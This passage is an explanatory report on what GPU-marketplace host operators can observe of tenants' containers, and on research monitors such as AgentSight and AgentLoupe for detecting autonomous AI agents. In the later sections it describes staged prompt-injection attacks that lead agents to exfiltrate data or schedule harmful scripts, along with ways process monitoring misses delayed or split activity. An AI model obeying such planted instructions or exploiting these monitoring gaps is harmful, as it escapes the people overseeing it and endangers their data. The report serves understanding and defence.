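# What independent GPU host operators can see of their tenants' containers

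## How GPU marketplaces work and why the host has root

A GPU marketplace connects people who own graphics processors, the chips that run most AI software, with people who want to rent them. The owner may be a data centre or someone with a gaming computer at home. Akash runs its marketplace through a public blockchain. Vast.ai is a company that lists other people's machines on its website, and Lium is a similar platform. The host is the person or company that runs a machine (called a "provider" on Akash and a "GPU provider" on Lium). The tenant rents the machine under an agreement called a lease and decides what it runs.

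The tenant's program therefore runs on a stranger's computer. How much the host can learn about the program matters to any tenant with secrets to keep. It also bears on the newer question of whether a host could notice that a tenant's program was an autonomous AI agent, meaning AI software that acts with no accountable person directing it.

### A rental on Akash

The tenant first writes a file listing the programs to run, the processors, memory, storage and GPUs they need, and the highest price the tenant will pay. According to Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*, the tenant then submits a transaction to the blockchain with a deposit, and an order opens on the marketplace for about five minutes.

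According to Akash Network's *Provider Service Overview*, each host in the auction runs a program that watches the blockchain for new orders, checks them against the free capacity of the host's machines, calculates a price by a rule the host has configured, and submits a bid. Bids usually arrive within two minutes. The tenant accepts one, which creates the lease. In the 2026 conference talk *Akash Network*, Moore summarizes the negotiation as three signed messages: the tenant's request, the hosts' bids and the tenant's acceptance.

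Up to this point, the host has learned little from the order beyond resources and price. The tenant now sends the manifest, the detailed instructions for starting the job, directly to the winning host without putting it on the blockchain. Akash Network's *How does Security work on Akash?* describes how both sides prove who they are with certificates, so that the manifest reaches the right host. The host's software closes the lease if the manifest doesn't arrive within the default five minutes, according to Akash Network's *Manifest Service*.

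Once the manifest arrives, the host's machines download and start the tenant's software, typically within a minute. They use Kubernetes, an open-source system for running packaged programs across a group of computers. Payment leaves the tenant's deposit with each new blockchain block, about every six seconds. The tenant can stop at any time. The host can also end the lease, but only the tenant can close the underlying deployment, according to Akash Network's *provider faq and guide*.

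The tenant chooses the program and the host, and the blockchain stores the terms. Everything from the download onward happens on computers the host controls.

### The same rental on Vast.ai

On Vast.ai the host does more of the setup beforehand. The host installs Ubuntu, NVIDIA's drivers and Vast.ai's hosting software, and opens network ports. *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*, the company's page for prospective hosts, also lists an identity check and a hosting agreement. The host then sets a price and an end date, and the machine appears in the search results.

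A Vast.ai tenant first finds an offer and then accepts it, as described in *Creating Instances with the API*. To accept, the tenant sends a request to Vast.ai, not to the host, with the name of the software package to run, the disk size, the ports to open, the start-up commands and the environment variables (named settings that a program reads when it starts). Vast.ai's software on the host's machine then starts the job with Docker, a widely used tool for running packaged programs.

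According to Vast.ai's *Docker Execution Environment*, the tenant sets most of the container's options, while the platform fixes the tenant's share of the machine. A tenant who rents one GPU of four gets a quarter of the processor capacity as a baseline. Two tenants never share a GPU at the same time, but they may well hold different GPUs in the same computer. If the tenant wants to log in remotely or work in a browser notebook, Vast.ai's start-up script replaces the one in the tenant's package. Vast.ai also gives every rental an access key for its command-line tool. Some of what a host would find inside a Vast.ai rental therefore comes from the platform and reveals nothing about the tenant.

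According to Vast.ai's quickstart guide, *Sign up and rent your first GPU*, a package that is new to the machine takes 10 to 60 minutes to download, while one the machine has already stored starts quickly. The tenant ends the rental by deleting it.

### Containers, the kernel and root

On both platforms, the host's machine normally starts a container. The container begins as an image, a package that holds the program and the system tools, libraries and settings it needs. Akash Network's *Containers & Kubernetes* explains that an image becomes a container when it runs.

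An image does not include a kernel. The kernel is the core of an operating system, and every program must go through it to open a file, obtain memory or send something over the network. A virtual machine brings its own kernel. A container borrows the host's. The tenant's programs are ordinary processes on the host's system, and the host's kernel fences them off with two devices:

- Namespaces limit what a group of processes can see. Inside its namespaces, a container has its own list of processes, its own file tree and its own network connections, and it cannot name anything beyond them.
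- Control groups, or cgroups, limit what a group of processes can use. They cap and count its memory and processor time, and Vast.ai uses them to enforce each tenant's share.

(Kubernetes also has something called a namespace, and it is a different thing: an administrative folder that groups one tenant's containers together. Akash's hosts create one for each deployment.)

Root is the account that can read and change everything the operating system controls. The host has it because they set up the machine. Moore lists root access, or the equivalent, on every computer in the cluster as a requirement for becoming an Akash host. Vast.ai hosts install the operating system themselves. On both platforms, the host keeps that access throughout the rental.

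This is why the isolation works in only one direction. Process namespaces are nested, so a program that is process number 1 inside its container also has another number, perhaps 48,213, in the host's own list. Root on the host sees the container's processes next to all the others, while the tenant cannot see the host's processes. The container's files are likewise in directories on the host's disk, where root can also see them. A tenant may be root inside the container, but the kernel withholds most of the powers that would matter outside it. Vast.ai runs its tenants in such "unprivileged" containers, and Akash's hosts refuse privileged ones by default.

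Barring kernel flaws, container isolation protects tenants from one another and the host from its tenants. It does not protect tenants from the host's operator, because the host's kernel enforces the isolation and the operator, as root, controls that kernel.

Vast.ai's marketing article *Running Private AI Models Without the Risk of Data Exposure* (2025) describes containers as separate from the host system, but this separation only restricts the tenant's access to the host, not the host's access to the container. The article does concede that moving sensitive data through cloud infrastructure always carries some risk. SemiAnalysis tested Vast.ai for *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a comparison of GPU clouds, and confirmed that its reviewers were working inside a container and not a virtual machine.

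### What the platforms tell tenants

Lium is the bluntest of the three. Lium's *Pod Security* ("pod" is its word for a rented container) has a list of what a host can do on an ordinary machine:

- read any file in the container, including files that the program creates while running
- read the environment variables, with any passwords or keys in them
- read the memory of running processes, including keys that a program has already decrypted
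- observe unencrypted network traffic
- replace or modify the container itself

The last item lets a host alter the container as well as see into it, and so alter what the container reports. Lium adds that none of this is a bug, since a privileged process on the host can always inspect containers that share its kernel. Lium tells tenants never to upload private keys, wallet recovery phrases, database passwords, keys for services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, or valuable model weights, and to treat an ordinary pod as fully compromised once the rental ends.

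Akash's developers have acknowledged the same thing for years. Akash Network's *Trusted Execution Environment (TEE)* (2020) proposes protected hardware because hosts can obtain sensitive information by inspecting memory. Akash Network's *Environment Variables & Secrets* explains to tenants that their settings are unencrypted and appear both in the manifest that the host receives and inside the running container.

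Vast.ai warns tenants more gently. It advises them to encrypt sensitive data on disk, manage the keys elsewhere, and not store credentials in a rented instance, which suggests that hosts can read what is stored there. But it mainly argues, in *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*, that hosts have "limited incentive" to look, because a good standing on the platform takes time to build, misuse would ruin it, and finding a valuable dataset among many dull ones takes effort. It also cites six years without a major incident.

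The lack of complaints is weak evidence that hosts don't look, because a host can copy a container's memory from outside without leaving any sign the tenant could find. The argument from reputation is better, but it works poorly when tenants don't know who the host is. SemiAnalysis found that Vast.ai generally shows a host's location but not its identity. Vast.ai also offers a tier of certified data centres whose owners it has identified.

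### Permission and ability

A host that can read everything in a container may still have agreed not to. Vast.ai's hosts agree to isolate and protect the client's data under the company's data protection policy, and to use the rented hardware for no other purpose. Data-centre hosts also sign an agreement on data processing. Vast.ai's *Data Processing Agreement* limits access to personal data to people who strictly need it and binds them to confidentiality. These terms apply only to personal data, which excludes much of what a container holds, such as model weights or source code.

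TensorDock, a comparable marketplace, has a clearer rule. Its *Supplier Hosting Agreement* (2024) prohibits a host from accessing customer data, or any rented service a customer is using, without TensorDock's prior written consent. The rule does not mention the customer's consent.

Overclock Labs' *Terms of Service* (2026) govern a program for renting out home gaming GPUs on Akash. They contain no clause of their own about tenants' data, but they incorporate Akash's general terms by reference.

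These promises don't change what a host can do with root, but they do change what it risks by doing it. Under the TensorDock agreement, they also make it harder for hosts to watch for dangerous tenants. A host may ask to end the contract over a customer's illegal activity only with documented evidence, and the obvious way to get that evidence is to look inside the rented machine, which the host has promised not to do. The agreement does accept that a host's security systems may identify malicious traffic and interrupt a customer's work, so the contract allows a host to monitor the network from outside the machine but not to read its memory.

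### Encryption on disk, in transit and in use

A tenant who does not want to rely on promises can use encryption, but how much it helps depends on where the data is. Data at rest is on a disk, data in transit is moving across a network, and data in use is in the machine's memory while a program works on it.

Suppose a tenant rents a GPU to run a private language model and encrypts the model file before uploading it. The host finds only scrambled bytes on the disk. When a user sends the model a question over TLS, the standard encryption for internet connections, anyone watching the cable also sees only scrambled bytes. But TLS protects data only between its two endpoints, and one endpoint is the program in the container. That program has to decrypt the question before it can turn it into the numbers that the model takes as input. It also has to decrypt the model file, so the key must be in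 memory at some point too. Specialised cryptography can compute on encrypted data directly, but the programs people ordinarily run on rented GPUs do not use it. The question, the model, the key and the answer are therefore all in memory in readable form, on a machine where the host has root.

Lium and Akash both recommend fetching secrets from an external vault when the program starts. This helps because the secret arrives later and can expire sooner, but it still passes through memory, so the same limit applies. In one of Akash's examples, the program receives the vault's access token as an environment variable, so a host who reads the manifest gets the token too.

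Encryption in transit is not automatic either. *Confidential Compute Comes to Akash*, by Akash co-founder Osuri, demonstrates a private language model with a sample query to a plain "http" address, so the connection has no TLS. Osuri wrote the article to introduce the trusted execution environment (TEE), the one technology that does protect data in use. In a TEE, the hardware encrypts memory to keep the machine's own operator from reading it. Tenants on Akash have to request a TEE, and few hosts offer one so far.

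### Training, inference and agents

Tenants use rented GPUs for two main kinds of AI work, training and inference. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference runs a trained model to produce output, such as the reply to a chat message.

An AI agent uses inference in a loop. A language model receives a task and outputs an action, such as a shell command to run or a web page to fetch. Ordinary software carries out this action, known as a tool call, and returns the result to the model, which outputs the next action. The loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it. The model needs a GPU unless it is small, but the program that runs the loop can run on a cheap laptop. The two can be on separate machines, so a host might be dealing with any of three arrangements.

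| Arrangement | Inside the host's container | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The agent's loop and the model | Only the sites and services that the agent contacts |
| (b) | The agent's loop | The model, which the agent reaches through a remote service |
| (c) | The model | The agent's loop and its tool calls |

In arrangement (a) the whole agent is in the host's hands: the instructions, the model's reasoning and every command.

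In (b), the commands still run on the host's machine, but the model runs in someone else's data centre. The rented GPU may sit idle or run a job the agent has started, such as training another model. The agent also needs a credential for the remote service. Lium suggests calling an outside model to keep valuable weights off a rented machine, but this is usually done with an API key, which is on Lium's list of things never to upload. Moore's talk shows how easy it is to put an agent on a marketplace. He deploys OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Akash from a ready-made template. People commonly connect OpenClaw to a commercial model service, which makes it a case of (b).

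Arrangement (c) is the hardest to recognise, because the container holds only a model server. One of Vast.ai's worked examples starts vLLM, an inference server, with a small DeepSeek model, and Osuri's demonstration does much the same with Ollama and a Llama model. The software in the container would be identical whether the requests came from a person typing into a chat window or from an agent running elsewhere, and only the content and pattern of the requests could differ.

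### Three meanings of "can see"

Saying that a host "can see" something about a tenant may mean one of three things, which are very different in practice: root access makes it possible to see, the host's software records it by default, or someone has examined it.

Lium's list fits the first meaning. It covers whatever a determined host could find with full use of the operating system, which is nearly everything in an ordinary container.

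By default, hosts record much less than root access lets them see, and they don't routinely copy tenants' memory. An Akash host's software stores the manifest, including environment variables, counts active orders and deployments, and logs events such as new leases. The host's cluster also holds whatever the tenant's program prints to its log, because the tenant reads that log through the host. An agent that prints each of its steps would leave a readable record of them there, while one that prints nothing would leave almost no trace.

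Actual examination is rarer still, as far as anyone can tell. An Akash host's software can bid on a job, start it, collect the payment and clear up afterwards without anyone inspecting it. Osuri writes that the network's protection used to depend partly on the assumption that operators lacked the time or incentive to inspect individual containers, and Vast.ai makes nearly the same argument about its own hosts. Neither says how many operators have looked. If they are right, that is somewhat reassuring for tenants, but it also makes hosts less useful for detecting autonomous agents, because an operator with too little interest to steal a tenant's data is unlikely to study what kind of program is using it.

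## What the deployment request, image and disk reveal

A host knows a fair amount about a job before any of the tenant's code runs, because the tenant has to describe the job to start it. Reading the description takes no special skill, since the host's own software needs most of it to run the job.

### What Akash makes public

According to Akash Network, the blockchain entry for a deployment contains the tenant's wallet address, the deposit, the groups of resources the tenant wants and a hash of the manifest. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. It changes whenever the file changes, but nobody can work out the file's contents from it.

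Akash Network's *Akash Provider FAQ and Guide* includes a host's log from May 2022 that shows an order for a tenth of a processor core, 2.5 GB of memory, 256 MB of disk and one network endpoint. The order includes the highest price the tenant will pay, but no image name, command or port number. The host's software finishes bidding about a third of a second after the order arrives.

Moore notes that every bid, price and hardware promise stays on the public ledger permanently. The host can therefore look up what a tenant's wallet address has rented from others, at what price and for how long, which the container itself may not show. But the address is a pseudonym, and it doesn't show whether a person, a company or software controls it.

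The hash also reveals a little. In permissionlessweb's *akash-deploy-rs*, an independent library for deploying to Akash, the same manifest always produces the same hash. An outsider who suspected that a tenant was using a published template could therefore hash the template and compare the two. This works only if the tenant changed nothing, since even adding a password to the settings would change the hash.

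### What the Akash host receives privately

The manifest gives the image name, start command, environment variables and ports to open, none of which are in the order. The host's software receives it as readable text, checks that the resources match the lease and that any requested web addresses are free, and passes it to Kubernetes. Akash Network's published code for this step selects the part of the manifest that belongs to the host's own lease, so a tenant who splits a deployment between two hosts apparently shows each host the other's part too.

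The environment variables are often the most revealing part. Akash Network's examples for tenants include a database address with a user name and password, Amazon cloud keys and a key for the payment company Stripe. Even without a value, a variable called STRIPE_SECRET_KEY suggests that the program handles payments. Similarly, a key for a commercial model service suggests that the container sends requests to a model elsewhere. An agent in arrangement (b) would do this, but so would an ordinary chatbot or translation tool.

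The host's cluster keeps each manifest as a Kubernetes record. A host can use the commands in Akash Network's *Lease Management* to list all the manifests, each labelled with the tenant's wallet address, and print any one of them. The older guide prints one from 2022, which specifies an image called "pengbai/docker-supermario", port 8080 inside the container and 256 MB of memory. From this, a host could make a good guess at what the tenant was running. Akash Network's *Operations* lists retrieving manifests among a host's day-to-day tasks.

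During a lease, Akash Network allows the tenant to change the manifest's image version, environment variables and start command without finding a new host, but not the ports or the amount of memory, storage or GPU. The tenant's software sends the revised manifest to the host, which can read the changes, and sends a new hash to the blockchain, where outsiders can see only that something changed.

Some hosts have wanted to act on this information. Akash Network's *Close Leases Based on Image* provides a script that ends leases whose image is on a list, which the host must first fill in. The sample entries are programs that sell a machine's internet connection to third parties. The script can act only once the lease exists, because the host doesn't know the image until the manifest arrives. If the host listed a well-known image name that an agent ran under, the script would end the agent's lease,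 along with those of every harmless user of the same image.

### What a Vast.ai host receives

Vast.ai has no public ledger, and the company passes the tenant's settings to the host. Tenants usually take most of those settings from a template, a reusable configuration described in Vast.ai's *Template Settings*. Docker keeps a configuration file for each container on the host's disk, and anyone with root access can print the container's image, command and environment variables with a standard Docker command.

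Anyone can search for public templates, so Vast.ai tells tenants to keep secrets out of them and to put sensitive values in their account settings instead. This hides the values from people browsing templates but not from hosts, because Vast.ai adds them to every container the tenant launches. A key saved for one project therefore also goes to the hosts of the tenant's other projects.

Making an image private hides it from the public but not from the host. Images normally come from a registry, an online library of images. Downloading a private one requires a login, which the tenant has to supply to the host's machine. Akash tenants also put their registry credentials in the deployment file, according to Moore. Depending on how the tenant set up the login, it may give the host access to other images too.

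Vast.ai also adds its own variables, which *Docker Execution Environment* lists. Most contain no information about the tenant, but one holds the tenant's public SSH key, the half of a login key pair that is safe to share. The host can't use this key to log in to anything, but could use it to recognise a returning customer, because it stays the same across rentals until the tenant changes it. Another variable holds the access token for the browser notebook, which a host could use to open the notebook as the tenant does.

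Port numbers are a smaller clue to what a tenant is running. Vast.ai maps each container port to a random external port, so a server using port 8081 inside the container may be reached from outside at port 33526. The host can see both numbers, and the internal one is more informative because many programs have a default port.

### Reading an image

An image is a stack of layers. Docker's *Storage drivers* explains that each layer records only the files added, changed or removed relative to the layer below. When Docker downloads an image, it stores each layer in a directory on the host's disk, where root can read it without starting the container.

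The layers can contain more than the tenant meant to send. If a tenant copies a project folder into an image and deletes a password file from it in the next step, a program in the finished container won't find the file, but it is still in the earlier layer. Docker gives the example of a cache directory that still adds to the image's size after a later step deletes it. The image's build history often includes the commands that produced each layer, so a host may also learn how the tenant assembled the program.

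A host can read an image faster by comparing its layers with ones it already knows. Each layer's identifier is calculated from its contents, so identical layers have the same identifier. In one of Docker's demonstrations, a second image adds 261 bytes to a base of 7.75 MB. A host could skip the familiar base and read only the 261 bytes. According to *Vast.ai Base Docker Image*, Vast.ai's hosts keep commonly used layers on disk to start containers faster, so the layers a machine has to download are usually the less common ones.

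The layers can also outlast the rental, because the host's machine keeps them for the next tenant until something deletes them. On new installations, recent versions of Docker Engine keep two copies of each layer by default, one compressed and one unpacked.

### Files, volumes and logs

When the container starts, Docker adds a writable layer on top of the image. Everything the program creates or changes goes there unless the tenant has attached separate storage. This includes code the program downloads after starting, model weights, training checkpoints and, for an agent that keeps notes, its saved instructions and past conversations. Those instructions and conversations may be the best evidence of an agent that a host could find on a disk, because they can describe the agent's task in plain language.

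A volume stores data that should outlive the container. Docker's *Volumes* describes it as a directory on the host that Docker connects to the container. Docker calls reading or changing a volume directly "unsupported" because this can damage the data, but root can still do it. Akash's persistent storage also stays with the host. Moore warns that tenants who switch hosts lose their data, but the old host may still have it.

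| Place on the host's disk | What root may find there | When it normally disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Image layers | Program code, bundled model weights, default settings, keys left in by mistake | When the host clears unused images |
| Writable layer | Downloaded code and weights, checkpoints, notes, saved conversations | When the container goes |
| Volumes | Databases, datasets, results | When someone deletes the volume |
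| Logs | Whatever the program prints | When the container goes, unless the host keeps a copy |

Akash's guide to environment variables has a debugging recipe that prints every variable to the log each time the container starts. A tenant who forgot to remove it would log every password stored in a variable, even those the program itself never prints.

Vast.ai promises in *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance* that it destroys data immediately when a tenant deletes a rental. This can only apply to the copy that the platform's software manages, because a host who copied the files earlier still has them. On Akash, the normal clean-up sometimes fails and leaves workloads in the cluster after their lease has closed. *Lease Management* shows hosts how to find these workloads and advises checking the logs before deleting anything by hand.

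### An example: the Ollama deployment

Osuri's demonstration of a private language model on Akash comes with a complete deployment file. It requests a TEE in a single line. Without that line the file describes an ordinary rental, and a host who won the lease would learn the following:

- The order asks for one NVIDIA GPU of any model, four processor cores, 16 GB of memory and 20 GB of disk. The price limit works out at about $60 an hour, though this is a ceiling and not necessarily what the tenant expects to pay.
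- The image is "ollama/ollama:latest", the standard release of Ollama, a popular open-source program for running language models.
- The open port is 11434, the one Ollama normally uses, and anyone on the internet can reach it.
- The start command launches the server, waits until it responds and then downloads llama3.2:3b, a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters.
- The file sets no environment variables, so the host finds no password and no key for an outside service. It attaches no persistent storage either.

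From this the host can reasonably conclude that the job is inference, since Ollama runs models and doesn't train them. The model takes up about 2 GB, and the disk has room for several more like it, but not for a 70-billion-parameter model in the usual compressed form. This limit holds for the whole lease because the tenant can't enlarge the disk during that time. Once the download finishes, the host can use root access to confirm that the model's files match the published ones.

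The file doesn't show who will send prompts to the model, or why. The same file would work for a student doing homework, a shop with a customer-service chatbot, or someone running an agent on a home laptop that calls the model over the internet, as in arrangement (c). Even the tenant may not know all the users, because the port is open and the file sets no password, so anyone who finds the address could use the model.

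A host could learn a little from Ollama's log, which normally records the time, duration and sender's network address for each request, although on a cluster the address may belong to an intermediate machine. By default the log doesn't include the prompts' text, which the host would have to look for in memory or network traffic. The host could also send the model its own question, but the answer would reveal nothing about the other users.

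### Why the image is weak evidence of purpose

The Ollama file names the model it will run, but many deployments start from an image that could be used for almost anything. Vast.ai's *Advanced Setup* says the simplest way to customise a rental is to pick a general-purpose image, such as Vast.ai's own base image or its PyTorch one, and set a variable to the web address of a script. When the container first starts, it fetches the script, which installs software and downloads models. Two tenants could start from the same image and end up with different workloads, one an image generator and the other a training run.

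The host can still find the script's address in the environment variables and the files it installs on the disk. But the host has to read the disk after the job has started, which takes more work than checking an image name, and repeat the check if the contents change. Akash describes a similar method in which the program downloads its settings from a web address at startup. A Vast.ai startup script can also overwrite files inside an image, so even a familiar image may not run as its publisher built it.

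An image's name also doesn't reliably identify the software in it. The tag "latest" refers to whatever version the publisher released most recently, so the same name can refer to different software in different months, and tenants can give their own images any name. The layer identifiers are much better evidence of which software an image contains, but they don't show what the tenant uses it for.

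That matters most for serving programs such as Ollama and vLLM. If people running agents and people running chatbots choose Ollama equally often, finding it on a machine doesn't help the host tell which of the two the tenant is running. An image that contains an agent program is better evidence. A host who finds OpenClaw, for example, can be fairly sure that the tenant intends to run an agent. But the agent may not be autonomous in the sense that matters here, because a tenant can use the same image while reading and approving every step.

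### What disk encryption can hide

If a tenant encrypts a file before uploading it, and the rented machine only stores the file and never receives the key, the host can see the file's size and when it changed but not its contents. A stolen or discarded disk also reveals nothing useful. Once a program on the machine has to use the file, though, the key must be in memory, where the host can read it.

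The host may get the key even earlier. If the tenant puts the key in an environment variable or the start command, the host receives it with the other settings, quite possibly before the encrypted file arrives. If the key is inside the image, the host receives it in one of the layers. A tenant can keep the key out of the image and the manifest by connecting after the container has started and typing it in, but the key will still be in memory.

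Decrypted data can also end up back on the disk. Some programs expect to open a model as an ordinary file, so the tenant first decrypts it into the writable layer, leaving a readable copy next to the encrypted one. Docker's storage guide also mentions swapping, in which a machine short of memory may write some of the memory's contents to disk, and an experimental checkpoint feature that saves a running container's state so that it can resume later. Either could put a key or a decrypted prompt on the host's disk even if the tenant's program saves nothing.

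Encryption works better for results. A program can encrypt its output with a public key while the tenant keeps the private key off the host's machine. A host who later looks at the disk can't read the output, but one who was watching the memory when the program produced it could have read it then.

Phala's *Environment Variables* describes how the TEE-based cloud service gets around the problem of delivering the key. The tenant's computer encrypts the secrets before sending them, and only the protected hardware can decrypt them. An ordinary container has nowhere to decrypt secrets out of the host's reach.

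## What root can see of running processes and memory

A tenant can keep a secret out of the manifest and off the disk, but their program still has to run as processes and hold readable data in memory. In an ordinary container, the host's kernel manages both. The host operator can list the processes, record what they do, or copy their memory, each of which takes more skill than the last.

### The process list

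Linux presents every running process as a directory of small files under /proc, which tools such as ps read to list the processes. On the host, that list includes every container's processes. A process can't move to a different PID namespace after it starts, according to the Linux man-pages' *pid_namespaces(7)*, so a tenant can't hide a process from the host's list without breaking into the kernel.

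Reading another process's details can require a privilege called CAP_SYS_PTRACE, as Nakryiko explains in a 2025 patch to the Linux documentation. Root on the host normally has it, and can find out the following about each process:

- its name and command line, which is the command that started it with all its options
- its parent, the process that started it
- the files, devices and network connections it has open
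- the environment variables it started with

The command line for llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models, contains the model file's location, the generation settings and often the first prompt, according to *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026). Open files show which process is using the GPU. In *Reverse-engineering NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint for faster cold starts*, Finn found that even a tiny GPU test program had 24 open connections to NVIDIA's driver.

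The process list can mislead, though. According to the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_cmdline(5)* (2026), a program can overwrite its own command line after starting, so the host may not see the real command. The file of environment variables leaves out any changes the program makes after starting, according to the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)* (2026). A password that the program fetches from a vault won't appear there, although it will be in memory. When a process exits, Linux normally reassigns its surviving children to the container's first process, so the list no longer shows what started them.

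The list also shows only the processes running when the host checks. Linux keeps no history of them unless the host has turned on some form of auditing. A host who checked once an hour would find a model server that runs all day, but would miss almost every command an agent ran between checks.

### Servers, training jobs and agents in the list

The three kinds of job usually look quite different to a host who does watch the list closely.

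| Job | Processes that stay | Processes that come and go |
|---|---|---|
| Inference server | The server, sometimes with a few workers | Very few |
| Training | A launcher, one worker per GPU, helpers that load data | Few, mostly at the start and end |
| Coding agent | The program that runs the loop | Shells, compilers, test programs and scripts, often new ones for each tool call |

In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on real programming problems, with each task in its own container. The agent used a Claude model over the internet in 33 runs and a GLM model on a local GPU in 111. They found that the agent program started new processes for each tool call.

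Shell commands lasted four to six seconds on average, while reading or editing a file took less than half a second. In the GLM runs, shell commands took up 98.8% of the agent's tool time. Much of that time went to running the project's tests, and about a tenth went to installing packages. In 28 of the 33 Claude runs and 108 of the 111 GLM runs, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row, and in one case 56 times.

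A host would therefore see one program running for several minutes, with a shell under it and a test program under the shell. The shell and test program would then exit, and after a pause another shell would start. But a human developer debugging code also runs the same tests repeatedly, and an automated build system starts compilers far more often than an agent does. Zheng and colleagues compared their agents with published figures for batch jobs and web services, but not with developers working interactively. Short-lived shells are a good reason to look more closely at a container, but they don't prove that it is running an agent.

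The host may also run only part of the process tree. Agent systems commonly run their tools in separate containers from the program that coordinates them, and a coding agent may use a new container for each request (*Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, 2026). A host running one of the tool containers would see shells and compilers but no agent program above them. In arrangement (c), where the host runs only the model, the process list shows an ordinary inference server.

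### Recording system calls with eBPF

To catch a command that lasts half a second, the host needs a record from the moment it starts. System calls make this possible. A system call is a program's request to the kernel to do something, such as start another program, open a file or connect to a network address. Programs in an ordinary container send these requests to the host's kernel, and the host can record them with eBPF, the Linux facility for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, describe the mechanism, which works like this:

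1. The host, as root, loads a small monitoring program into the kernel.
2. A part of the kernel called the verifier checks the program. It rejects any program that it can't show will finish and use memory safely.
3. The host attaches the program to a hook, a point in the kernel's code such as the one where a new process starts.
4. Whenever a process reaches that point, the kernel runs the monitoring program, which can read the details of the event: which process it was, and which command, file or address it asked for.
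5. The monitoring program discards events the host doesn't care about and puts the rest in a ring buffer, an area of memory from which an ordinary program collects them. It can also keep tables between events, for example a list of every process descended from a container's first one.

If an agent runs a project's tests, the trace shows the shell starting, the test program starting under it, each file it opens and any connection it makes. The trace also keeps a record of which process started which, which the process list loses when a parent exits. The tenant doesn't have to install anything, and a program in an unprivileged container can't remove the monitor.

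A trace of system calls records in detail what a process did, but it gives little indication of why. A process that deletes forty files makes the same system calls whether it is cleaning up after a build or destroying someone's work.

An agent's reasons sometimes pass through the kernel as well. If the agent and its model run in the same container and communicate over an unencrypted local connection, their messages go through system calls as readable text, and a monitor can copy them. If the agent uses a remote model over TLS, the kernel receives only encrypted bytes, so the host has to capture the messages before encryption or after decryption.

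### Reading text at the encryption library

Most programs use a library for encryption, very often OpenSSL. To send a message, the program passes readable text to the library function SSL_write, which encrypts it, and the encrypted bytes then go to the kernel. To receive a message, the program calls SSL_read, which decrypts the incoming bytes and returns readable text.

Besides kernel hooks, eBPF can use hooks in ordinary programs and libraries, called user-space probes. A probe at the start of SSL_write can copy the text before the library encrypts it, and a probe at the end of SSL_read can copy the reply after the library decrypts it. The host needs no key and doesn't weaken the encryption, and the service at the other end receives the same message.

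For an agent in arrangement (b), this text is a nearly complete account of what the agent is doing. A typical request to the model service includes the agent's instructions, the conversation so far and a list of the tools it may use, and the reply contains the next action. The text will usually include the tenant's private data as well.

### AgentSight

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) combine the two kinds of probe in *AgentSight* to monitor AI agents. One probe records the agent's conversation with the model at the encryption library, and the other records the agent's effects on the machine in the kernel. They argue that either record alone is inadequate. For example, if a web page tricks an agent into adding a back door to some code, the agent's own log shows a script running successfully and the kernel trace shows a shell writing to a file, both of which look normal.

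To reduce the amount of data, AgentSight first tracks process creation, builds a tree of the agent's processes, and discards events from any process outside the tree before they leave the kernel. It then links each reply from the model to the actions that followed. An action counts as related if it comes from one of the agent's descendants, if it happens within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply, or if a file name, web address or command from the reply appears in the system call. AgentSight combines these clues and gives the merged record to a second language model, which is instructed to act as a security analyst and returns a written explanation and a confidence score.

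To measure the cost, the researchers ran Claude Code on three tasks, three times each with AgentSight and three times without:

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and describing a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling the repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average slowdown is 2.9%. A remote model's response time can easily vary by a second or more, so three runs are too few to measure the slowdown precisely. The runs do make a large slowdown unlikely, and a tenant would have trouble noticing a small one.

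In one test, the researchers staged an attack. They asked an agent to download and build a software project whose instructions pointed to a web page with a hidden command. The command made the agent send a list of the machine's user accounts to an outside server, as if this were a normal part of the build. AgentSight recorded 521 events, from the first visit to the web page to the list leaving the machine, and merged them into 37. The second model gave the trace a high attack score because the agent's actions didn't fit its stated goal.

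In another test, a research agent kept calling a search tool with the same wrong settings, and the second model identified the loop and its cause. In a third, AgentSight monitored six coding agents working together. The 3,153 events left after merging showed the agents delaying each other by locking the same files.

These cases show that the method can work, but not how often. The researchers report no tests on a collection of harmless sessions, so there is no false-alarm rate. A host with hundreds of harmless tenants would need to know that rate before acting on a score.

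### What AgentLoupe and Agent-Warden changed

AgentSight loses track of an agent's actions when the agent schedules them for later. If an agent uses the system's scheduler to run a script in an hour, AgentSight's filter discards the event because the scheduler isn't a descendant of the agent. The delay is also far longer than AgentSight's half-second window. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) handles this with labels. When a probe at the encryption library captures a new prompt, AgentLoupe gives the process a label that identifies the conversation. The label passes to the process's children, to files the process writes, and to processes that later open those files. Network connections can also carry the label.

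The researchers tested AgentLoupe on two staged attacks. In one, an agent scheduled a harmful script for later. In the other, one session planted an instruction in a file that a separate session later obeyed. AgentLoupe traced each attack back to the conversation that caused it. Over five runs of each task, it slowed reading a repository by 4.5%, writing code by 8.0% and compiling by 7.7%. With the labels switched off, compiling was 0.1% faster than with no monitoring, which gives some idea of the noise in these measurements. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread.

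Agent-Warden doesn't read prompts. Someone specifies which process is the agent, and Agent-Warden marks that process. The mark passes to child processes, to files that a marked process writes and to processes that read those files. When a marked child exits, its parent is marked too, even if it never used the child's results, so Agent-Warden will sometimes connect unrelated things.

Cui and colleagues tested Agent-Warden on a prewritten chain of events in which an agent's script wrote and renamed a file and an unrelated program read it. Agent-Warden recovered the whole chain in all 120 runs, across two versions of the software and two types of processor. This is good evidence that it applies its rules reliably, but a prewritten chain is much tidier than a real agent's work. Agent-Warden slowed an artificial workload of rapid process and file operations by 0.2% to 3.5%. It misses data that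 moves through pipes, shared memory or network connections, and it loses its marks on files when the machine restarts.

Agent-Warden records which programs ran and which files they touched, but it does not copy the tenant's conversations. A host using it would intrude less on the tenant but would also learn much less about what a program was for.

### From an owner's agent to a stranger's container

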